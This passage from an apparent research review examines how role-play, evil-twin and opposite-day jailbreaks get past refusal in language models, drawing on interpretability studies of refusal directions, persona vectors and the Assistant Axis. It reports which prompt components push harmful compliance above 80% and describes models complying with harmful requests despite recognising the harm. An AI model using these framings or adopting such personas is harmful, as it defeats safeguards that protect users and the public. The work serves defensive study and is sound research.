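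Ablating one of these independent directions makes the model refuse less but leaves the difference-of-means direction as strong as before. Prompts can have a similar effect. Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to reduce one of the independent directions, and the suffixes succeeded 36% of the time. A framing could do the same, and a researcher who measured only the difference-of-means direction might then wrongly conclude that the framing had left refusal intact. So when a jailbreak study finds only a small drop in that direction, like the one under Evil Confidant, the framing may still suppress refusal in a broader sense.

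But the broader version is also harder to test, because if researchers find no suppression along one direction, there are always others to try. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because they trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by ablating or adding the difference-of-means direction.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of requests that models decline. Some categories cover harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that are too vague to answer, requests that assume the model has a body, or harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6,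 and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Joad and colleagues describe directions with these cosines as distinct, while Ball and colleagues treat the same range as evidence of similarity between jailbreaks. Both descriptions are fair, because when two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, each has a substantial component along the other (length 0.5) and a larger one at right angles to it (about 0.87).

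Despite these differences, steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, arranged so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each group. On Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on the prompts that called for it and at least 93% on the harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% would hide many differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues report broadly the same trade-off at lower steering strengths. On Qwen 7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rates, leaving them at 50% and 47%.

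The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused. Directions from harmful requests made the model mention safety or illegality, and the direction from requests that assume a body made it point out that it isn't human. A possible explanation, found with sparse autoencoders, is that the 11 directions draw on a core of shared features, plus features specific to a style or subject. Adding any of the directions strengthens the shared features, which is enough to cause a refusal.

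Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues measured how many refusals each direction removed on a pool of prompts from all the categories, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The direction from general safety refusals removed 12.5% on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama 3 8B and 1.8% on Gemma. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The mixture's success supports a common component, and the weak results for single categories show that a direction from one kind of request can miss much of it. However, they also report that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% on Gemma.

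### Different causes with the same last step

A shared last step is plausible because many different directions can push a model into refusing, and a correction derived from one jailbreak works on others. But the earlier causes could still be completely different, as a small example shows.

Suppose that activations have three components, for refusal, for a reversed rule and for a villainous character. An opposite-day game shifts a request by (−1, 1, 0), and an evil-twin persona shifts it by (−1, 0, 1). The game affects the rule, the persona affects the character, and both lower refusal by 1. The cosine between the shifts is

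((−1)(−1) + (1)(0) + (0)(1)) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

which is in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. If we now subtract the game's shift from the persona's, we get

(−1, 0, 1) − (−1, 1, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

Refusal is back to its normal value, so the correction has transferred. But the villain persona is still fully present, and the correction has shifted the rule component by −1, although the persona had never changed that component. An experimenter who measured only cosines and refusal would get exactly the results expected from a shared mechanism, even though the two framings had nothing in common before the last step.

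Role-play results suggest that the persona can matter even after refusal is amplified. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 paper that includes models built without attention, isolates the direction that a role-play wrapper adds to a harmful request. This persona direction had a cosine of −0.30 with the refusal direction, so the wrapper partly opposed refusal, but most of its effect was in other directions. Amplifying refusal alone left the attack with a 38.0% success rate, and also removing the persona direction lowered it to 17.5%. That second step should have added little if a weak refusal signal had been the whole problem.

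Removing the persona direction without amplifying refusal left the attack's success rate at 79.5%, so the persona didn't fully explain the attack either. The wrapper's shift had a negative cosine with the refusal direction in all the non-transformer models, but it was aligned with refusal in the transformers, the design behind nearly all the chat models discussed here. The suppression view predicts the opposite for transformers, although the measured shift is an average over many requests and may not reflect the ones where the attack succeeded.

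The suppression view explains why jailbreaks whose texts have little in common can respond to the same correction, and it gives developers something specific to monitor or train against. It doesn't explain why the signal falls. The model may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and not acted on it. It may also have adopted a character who wouldn't refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the same requests with and without a role-play wrapper and intervenes on individual components to try to separate some of these possibilities. Kumar and Ahuja also point to evidence that different attack strategies get past refusal by different mechanisms, which would make any single account of the earlier steps wrong.

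The framings also have effects that a loss of refusal doesn't reproduce. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction didn't appear to change a model's personality, whereas an evil-twin prompt produces a character with its own voice and aims as well as an answer. Opposite day is a clearer case. The questions that Lampinen and colleagues asked were harmless, so the model had nothing to refuse, yet the game reversed most of its answers. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their 13 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and overlaps with topics that models tend to refuse, fell by 1 to 6 points. The two studies used different models and tests, but these drops are far smaller than a reversal of most answers.

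## Second view: the framings change the character being played

The second view is that inverted-norm framings work the way an evil-twin prompt does, by getting the model to play a different character, and that the model stops refusing because the new character wouldn't refuse. This view builds on the idea, which Marks and colleagues favour, that the Assistant is only one of the characters a chat model can play.

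In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out the general idea, mainly for base models, which have only been pre-trained. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what that assistant would say, but this changes if later turns suggest a different sort of speaker. On their account, a jailbreak gets the model to play a nastier part that the training text made available. It doesn't expose the model's true self, because there is none behind these parts.

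The model also doesn't have to settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. When a chatbot plays this role and the user asks for the answer at the end, it names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates the answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Similarly, a range of characters is possible at the start of a conversation, and each turn narrows it.

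Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents these characters internally. Their account describes behaviour, and it could be true even if every framing worked by weakening a refusal signal. To be an alternative to the suppression view, the second view must also include the claim that the activations encode which character is speaking and that a framing works by changing this encoding.

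### The Waluigi hypothesis

Cleo Nardo's 2023 Waluigi hypothesis, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, offers a reason why the new character is so often the Assistant's opposite. According to the hypothesis, training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. A description of the Assistant already identifies the traits that matter, so an evil-twin prompt can specify the opposite character by reversing them. Fiction may also contribute. The wiki entry *waluigi effect* points to "Evil All Along" plots, in which a character who seemed good turns out to be the villain.

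A villain can also pretend to be good for a while, but a sincere helper has no reason to act like a villain. Suppose the conversation fits two characters equally well, a helper who never insults the user and a disguised villain who does so in one reply out of five. A single insult permanently rules out the helper. Each polite reply only multiplies the odds of a villain by 0.8, so ten polite replies lower them from even to about 1 to 9. The villain is therefore hard to leave once it has appeared, but it won't necessarily appear, even in a long conversation.

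The wiki entry counts DAN and most other chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect. They are weak evidence for it, because the hypothesis is that training makes the opposite character easier to evoke than it was before. A base model will write a villain's lines without any jailbreak, so in absolute terms training seems to make villains harder to evoke. A more plausible version is that training makes the Assistant's opposite easier to evoke than other characters who are equally far from the Assistant. The blog post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* also questions the hypothesis, arguing that training a model towards a simple property shouldn't make the opposite any easier to elicit if the training text already contains both.

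Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised model. They treat the model as a combination of simpler predictors, which stand in for characters. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as the next word, and the whole model multiplies them together:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

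The weights β are nonnegative and sum to 1. One of the predictors is Luigi. Another predictor is anti-aligned with Luigi if it tends to give high probability to outcomes that Luigi gives low probability, or more exactly, if its log-probabilities and Luigi's have a negative covariance under P.

Now raise Luigi's weight by δ, but require that the model's log-probabilities change by no more than ε overall. If ε is small, something has to cancel most of the push from Luigi. Either predictors that agree with Luigi lose weight, or anti-aligned ones gain it. If the ones that agree with Luigi keep their weight and there is a single anti-aligned predictor, Waluigi, then Waluigi has to gain. In the simplest case, Waluigi's preferences are the exact negative of Luigi's, and we measure both on a scale where Luigi's have size 1. Waluigi's weight must then rise by at least

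δ − ε

ignoring terms that become negligible for small changes. If Luigi gains 0.10 and the model may change by only 0.02, Waluigi gains at least 0.08.

The weights must still sum to 1, so something else must lose at least 0.18. This can't happen in the single-Waluigi case as Lee and colleagues state it, because every predictor other than Waluigi counts as aligned with Luigi, and none of those may lose weight. Their more general inequality avoids the problem by allowing the weight to come from, for example, a predictor that assigns every outcome the same probability. Taking weight from that predictor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

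The result assumes that the model barely changes. This is partly realistic because developers often penalise drift during training, but post-training is meant to change how the model behaves. When ε is large enough, the bound no longer requires Waluigi's weight to increase. The theorem also concerns only Waluigi's weight in the combination, which isn't the same as how easily a prompt could bring Waluigi out.

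Above all, the theorem doesn't show that real models contain such predictors. Lee and colleagues prove that any model of this kind can be split into any number of different predictors, so finding a Waluigi in one of the splits may not reveal anything about how the model works. They call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names and don't claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model.

### Persona vectors

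Looking for characters inside a real model requires a way to measure them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one in 2025, the persona vector, which is a direction for a single character trait. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to extract it. The experimenter begins with the name of a trait, such as evil, and a short description. A separate language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, one designed to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both. For each reply, the experimenter averages the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of the reply, and then takes a difference of means:

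v = mean(replies that show the trait) − mean(replies that don't)

This gives a vector for each layer, and the experimenter keeps the one that steers the model most strongly. The arithmetic is the same as for the refusal direction, except that it compares two ways of answering instead of two kinds of request.

Adding a multiple of the vector as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. According to Lambert, adding 0.5 times the evil vector makes a model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 times leads it to suggest manipulation and deception, and 2.5 times produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits.

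For inverted-norm framings, the most important persona-vector measurement is the one taken before the reply begins. Lambert reports that projecting the last prompt token's activation onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a related result using system prompts written by a language model. The prompts called for a trait at one of five levels, with five prompts for each level, and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. The relationship was notably weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

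These results fit the second view, because they suggest that a prompt changes the model's representation of a trait before the model starts to answer. But the vector might simply encode the instruction, which would be enough to predict the replies well if some prompts ask for an evil character and others for a kind one. A harder test would be to hold the prompt fixed and check whether the projection predicts which questions the model will answer in character. Steering is better evidence that the vector affects behaviour, though it doesn't show that an evil-twin prompt works through the same vector.

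The geometry of persona vectors also bears on the Waluigi hypothesis. Lambert describes how Feng and colleagues extracted separate vectors for the two ends of each of five personality dimensions. Opposite ends pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.843 between "outgoing" and "solitary", while vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular. A model that stores traits this way could represent an opposite character by reversing a few signs. However, the method favours this result, because swapping the two groups of replies exactly reverses a persona vector. If the "solitary" replies resemble the ones used as a contrast for "outgoing", the two vectors will be nearly opposite almost by definition.

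### The Assistant Axis

An evil twin differs from the Assistant in many traits at once. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore studied whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and used a language model to help write five system prompts for each. Three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model rated whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the replies that did not play the role and averaged the activations of the rest into role vectors, with separate vectors for full and partial role play.

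They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. Along the first component, bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. This ordering was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on the first component, but much nearer the middle on the other leading components.

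This suggested a simpler definition that doesn't depend on principal components:

Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant replies) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

At each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Some of this structure may come from the design, because the model still identifies itself as an AI in partly played roles, and including those roles would tend to spread the vectors along such a line.

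Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer and a debugger. The models would normally play these roles while still saying that they were language models, but when steered away from the Assistant, they were more likely to adopt the role completely. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but under steering it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially from Llama and Gemma.

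The researchers also tested 1,100 persona attacks from the dataset that Shah and colleagues had built. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced the harmful replies, and steering away increased them slightly. (The same work introduced activation capping, which stops activations from moving too far from the Assistant end.)

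Steering towards the Assistant raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was asked, as an eco-extremist, how to disrupt a business, it suggested a boycott instead of the sabotage it had suggested before steering. If steering merely restored a lost refusal signal, it should have produced more refusals, so this result favours the character view. But in many of these attacks, as in Shah and colleagues' own tests, speaking in character is itself the harm, so undoing the character would remove the harm even if refusal was never involved.

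Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts how harmful a character is. Lu and colleagues had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question in the next. The position on the axis during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Activations at the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful characters available without determining which character the model plays.

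### A toxic persona

Something else must separate the demon from the angel. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a candidate while studying a different problem, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

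Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features became more active after such training. They steered with the 1,000 most promising and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

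The feature also responds to persona jailbreaks. The researchers took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' dataset and had a model pick out those that described a transgressive persona in detail. The feature's peak activation separated these from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other prompts in the dataset with 0.93. Shen and colleagues had identified far fewer than 15,000 jailbreaks, so those other prompts may include many that weren't attacks.

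This is the most direct evidence that evil-persona prompts activate a representation of a bad character. It is also evidence that inverted-norm framings do not all work the same way. Wang and colleagues distinguish persona jailbreaks from those that ask for harmful advice as part of a work of fiction, and the feature responds less to jailbreaks without a persona. But the jailbreak result is a correlation. The feature also responds to passages that users had flagged as offensive, so some of its activity may reflect the wording of the prompts. The steering experiments show that the feature can cause misalignment, but not whether it causes persona jailbreaks to succeed.

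Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that one kind of internal variable explains both phenomena. They use "character" for a lasting disposition that a model learns in training and "persona" for its expression in a particular context. A model could then have an evil character that stays hidden until a prompt activates it. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on evil replies to ordinary questions, then tried 100 malicious instructions inside prompts that suited an evil character but avoided the usual role-play keywords. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time on the altered Llama and 81% on the altered Qwen, compared with 1% and 0% on the original models.

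In the altered Qwen, successful attacks produced a much higher projection on the evil persona vector than direct malicious requests that failed. This comparison can't establish that the evil character caused the success. The researchers averaged activations over the replies, and only the replies to successful attacks contained malicious text, so the projections would probably have differed whatever the cause. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The result also comes from models already trained to be evil. The prompts almost always failed on the untouched models, so the result can't show how a framing succeeds against an ordinary assistant.

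### Villains in the training text

If a prompt can make a model play a villain without any training to be one, the model must have learned about villains earlier. Several results point to pre-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the role-played replies to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same principal components as in the chat model. They also found that steering base models towards the Assistant, along the Assistant Axis of the corresponding chat models, made them describe themselves more often as having supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. The Assistant's position among the characters seems to come partly from helpful people in the pre-training text.

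*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts persona vectors to base models, which don't follow instructions. It replaces the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, who is either malicious or devoted to human wellbeing, and has the model continue a text about what Alex would do. The resulting evil vector represents a character in a story, with no assistant involved.

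In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of text behind such features. They first found features that cause misalignment in four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, which activates on attempts to put an assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. Steering with it made 62% of the model's replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active almost never had this effect.

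The researchers then ran a million web documents through the models and collected the ones that activated 23 of these features most strongly. Many were about villains, manipulation and domination, including character descriptions from fan sites. Other features responded to a way of writing, such as irony or mockery, across unrelated subjects. The developers haven't published the models' training data, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a document can activate a feature without having helped create it.

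Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the documents. Lightly edited human text didn't produce coherent misalignment. In the best case, 4.6% of replies were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a language model generated from the same documents made up to 10.8% of replies misaligned, with only 5% incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such training may attach an existing villain to the role of the assistant rather than teach the model a new one. An evil-twin prompt might do the same temporarily by putting the villain into the assistant's side of the conversation, but they didn't test this on prompts.

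### Opposite day without a villain

Almost all of this evidence comes from prompts or training data that involve a character. An opposite-day game states a rule without naming a character, and the yes/no questions that Lampinen and colleagues asked did not call for villainous behavior. If the second view covers all inverted-norm framings, the game should still move the model's activations along a persona vector or away from the Assistant. None of these studies reports that measurement.

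The closest evidence comes from another of Wang and colleagues' ten features, "sarcastic advice". One of the chat excerpts that activate it most shows a game in which the assistant has to give opposite answers, and describes a bad password when the user asked about a good one. A related feature responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Opposite day might therefore evoke a joker, whereas the evil twin evokes a villain. Both framings would then change the character, but a correction for one wouldn't necessarily work on the other. This is a guess based on one excerpt. The researchers show that excerpt because it activated the feature strongly, so it doesn't establish how the feature responds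 to such games in general.

Training experiments offer a partial parallel, because they too reward wrong answers without naming a character. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, even when the subject was mathematics or science. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned other personas, including DAN and "AntiGPT". The model had apparently arrived at an opposite character without being given one. But training on wrong answers doesn't reliably produce a villainous character. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment and negligible evil in their two smaller models after training them on incorrect advice.

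There is also reason to expect a weaker effect from opposite day. In the earlier example, an insult was strong evidence for a villain because a sincere helper would never have produced it. A false answer would normally be evidence against an honest assistant for the same reason. But once a user has announced the game, an honest assistant who plays along will give false answers too, so those answers no longer distinguish the assistant from other characters. On this reasoning, false practice answers should move a model further from the Assistant when no one has announced a game.

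Lu and colleagues' conversations also suggest that the game might leave the model close to the Assistant. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept it near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures, demands that it reflect on its own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice moved it away. A quiz question looks more like a bounded task, but none of these conversations included reversed rules.

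An experiment could settle much of this by comparing four prompts: the announced opposite-day game, the same false answers without an announcement, an evil twin, and a harmless character such as the nineteenth-century sailor. The experimenter would measure activations at the assistant-start tokens, because activations during the reply would already reflect its false or harmful words. The experimenter would then reverse the movement along the persona directions and see whether the usual answers return. If the evil twin's refusals return but opposite day's false answers remain, the two framings don't share this mechanism.

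Without a measurement of this kind, the second view could be made true by definition. "A person playing opposite day" could count as a character, and then every change in behaviour would be a change of character. The view makes a testable claim about the game only if the character is one the model also represents outside the game, such as a joker or a liar.

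## Third view: the model recognises harm but does not act on it

On the third view, an inverted-norm framing leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact. It interferes later, at the point where that recognition would normally lead to a refusal.

Much of the evidence for the first two views also fits this one. The refusal signal can still fall, and a change of character may be why. The third view adds that the model recognises the harm before the refusal stage, which requires it to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Ablating the refusal direction can't show whether it does, because a model that used a single signal for both would also stop refusing.

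### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models refused harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. The models could still read the whole instruction, so at least part of the refusal seemed to form while they processed those tokens.

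The researchers therefore compared activations at two tokens, the last one of the instruction and the last one of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary requests make it hard to separate harmfulness from refusal. The researchers instead collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, all without jailbreaks. At the last instruction token, the activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions. At the last prompt token, they were closer to those for accepted harmless instructions. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern.

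The difference of means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. The two directions may differ partly because they were taken at different token positions, where a model could encode the same property along different directions.

Ordinary steering doesn't separate the two directions, because adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues got around this by changing the question. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. They give these two examples:

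| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb to "No" but did not change the answer about the cake. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer about the cake should have changed to "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction promotes words that express refusal, and that the harmfulness direction changes how harmful the request seems.

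In a comment on the researchers' forum summary of the work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting certain words. That seems right, but it weakens the refusal half of the test. If the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, it could also make the cake seem more harmful without changing the answer. The result for the harmfulness direction is safer, because there the answer moved to "Certainly", which a push towards refusal would be very unlikely to produce.

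Zhao and colleagues then took both readings on jailbreak prompts. The refusal reading was low overall, as the first view would predict, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some jailbreaks. They call these readings the model's "beliefs", meaning only which group of ordinary requests the activation is closer to. The harmfulness reading could also detect persuasion attacks, which argue for a request instead of disguising it. Zhao and colleagues report that it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts on Qwen 2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag harmful content. The reading also barely changed when they trained models to accept harmful instructions, so training can remove a refusal and leave the recognition of harm in place.

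Models don't recognise harm under every attack. The detector still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to keep the two directions coupled, finds that jailbreaks can suppress either one before the reply begins. Most of the effective jailbreaks discussed under the first view also lowered a harmfulness reading. However, Evil Confidant succeeded with only a slight drop, as we would expect if the persona took effect after the model had recognised the harm.

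Other evidence comes from what models write. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Qin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Knowing-but-doing* that models can comply with harmful role-play requests even when their written reasoning acknowledges the risks. The model very likely recognised the harm in those cases, although it might also have written the warning out of habit. In some of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that Franco read, the model declined the framing but then supplied the content, which looks similar from the outside. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attack without role play in which the model represents the harm internally but does not refuse.

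### From the request to the start of the reply

The most detailed test of this view on role play is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li. They took 520 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both versions inside four role-play framings of their own: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but no more than 10.4% on average when the requests were inside the framings.

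To follow what happened to the harm signal, the researchers computed a difference of means between the harmful and harmless versions, first for plain requests and then inside a framing. If p is the plain contrast and w is the contrast inside the framing, their score is

score = (w · p) / (p · p)

A score of 1 means the framing left the contrast as strong as before along its original direction. A score of 0 means no contrast remains along that direction, and −1 means the contrast has reversed. Harmfulness retention is the score over the request's tokens, and refusal transfer is the score over the assistant-start tokens. Each score is measured relative to the plain contrast at the same tokens.

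Suppose that the plain contrast at the assistant-start tokens is (4, 2) and the contrast inside the framing is (0, 1). Refusal transfer is then

(0 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 2 / 20 = 0.1

The contrast has shrunk to about 22% of its original length and rotated, so that its cosine with the plain contrast is about 0.45. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.45 gives the score of about 0.1. A framing that changed the contrast only to (3, 2) would have scored 16 / 20, or 0.8.

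The real scores were close to these. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers, for AdvBench requests that the model refused in plain form. The framing "succeeded" if the model stopped refusing.

| Model | Retention, framing succeeded | Retention, framing failed | Transfer, framing succeeded | Transfer, framing failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
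| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

Retention was high and hardly depended on whether the framing succeeded. If role play worked by hiding the harm in the request, retention should have been clearly lower when the framing succeeded. Transfer was low in all cases, and two to three times lower when the framing succeeded. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher transfer scores.

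Most of the loss came from the contrast getting shorter. On AdvBench, it kept between 88% and 99% of its length at the request, but only 17% to 29% at the assistant-start tokens. The researchers could compare successes with failures in 20 combinations of model, benchmark and framing. The contrast shrank more for the successes in all 20, but its direction changed more for them in only 13. A linear probe could still detect a contrast a fifth as long, so the shrinkage doesn't show that the model had lost the information by the time it began to answer.

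Failures were rare, so a few cases could sway the comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the academic framing failed on only four AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a reference contrast computed from separate requests, and left out framings with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 failures. The gap in transfer remained every time.

The models' design also guarantees part of the result. A chat model processes text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request cannot change the activations on the request. If a framing consisted only of closing instructions, retention would be 1 however the attack worked. The high retention is still informative because the framings here also put a persona and a scenario before the request, and those could have changed how the model processed it. But the difference between retention and transfer doesn't by itself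 show that a signal failed to travel from one place to the other.

The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so some of the change in those models could come from removing it. Gemma's two conditions differed only in the role play, because its template doesn't accept system messages, yet its scores look similar to the other models'.

The pattern extends beyond the original set-up. On Llama 3.1 70B, the security-exercise framing raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%, with an average retention of 0.74 and a transfer of 0.07 for the requests it switched from refusal to compliance. Program-generated role-play prompts, tested on 50 requests for each of three models, gave retention of 0.88 to 0.94 and transfer below 0.1. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering helped little, as it still complied harmfully with 91.1% of AdvBench requests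 in role play.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

To find out which parts of the framings did the work, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each one into a persona with its assignment, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They then tested all eight combinations, this time with the same system-message policy throughout. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B across both benchmarks:

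| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

(The rest of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful, such as safe discussion or off-topic text.)

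No part of the prompt has much effect alone, but any two together bring harmful compliance above 50%. The scenario and the instructions reinforce each other most. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. The scenario's effect was 35.0 points larger with the instructions than without them. When the prompt also had a persona, this interaction became slightly negative, at −9.2 points.

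Adding the persona to the scenario and instructions together raised harmful compliance by only 12.4 points. In the three-model averages, adding it to the scenario alone raised harmful compliance by 31.2 points, and adding it to the instructions alone raised it by 24.5. The 12.4-point figure is therefore weak evidence against the second view, that the character causes the compliance. The personas were also professionals with a plausible reason to handle dangerous material, not evil twins. In addition, a scenario or a set of instructions can imply a character without naming one.

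The judge models marked about 16% of the replies as uncertain. Even if every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable way, the two large effects would still be positive, meaning that harmful compliance would rise when the scenario is added to the instructions or the instructions to the scenario. The persona's 12.4-point effect and both interactions could change sign in that case.

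### Restoring refusal and what it costs

If a framing weakens the contrast at the assistant-start tokens, putting the contrast back should restore refusal. The researchers added a repair vector, p − w, at a single layer before the reply began, where p is the plain contrast and w is the contrast inside the framing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best settings restored refusal on every request that any of the four framings had turned from refusal to compliance. In Gemma and Qwen 2.5, the best settings restored refusal on between 71% and 100% of these requests, depending on the framing and benchmark. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, repair raised its refusal rate by about 99 percentage points under the security exercise but by 0.2 points under the military briefing.

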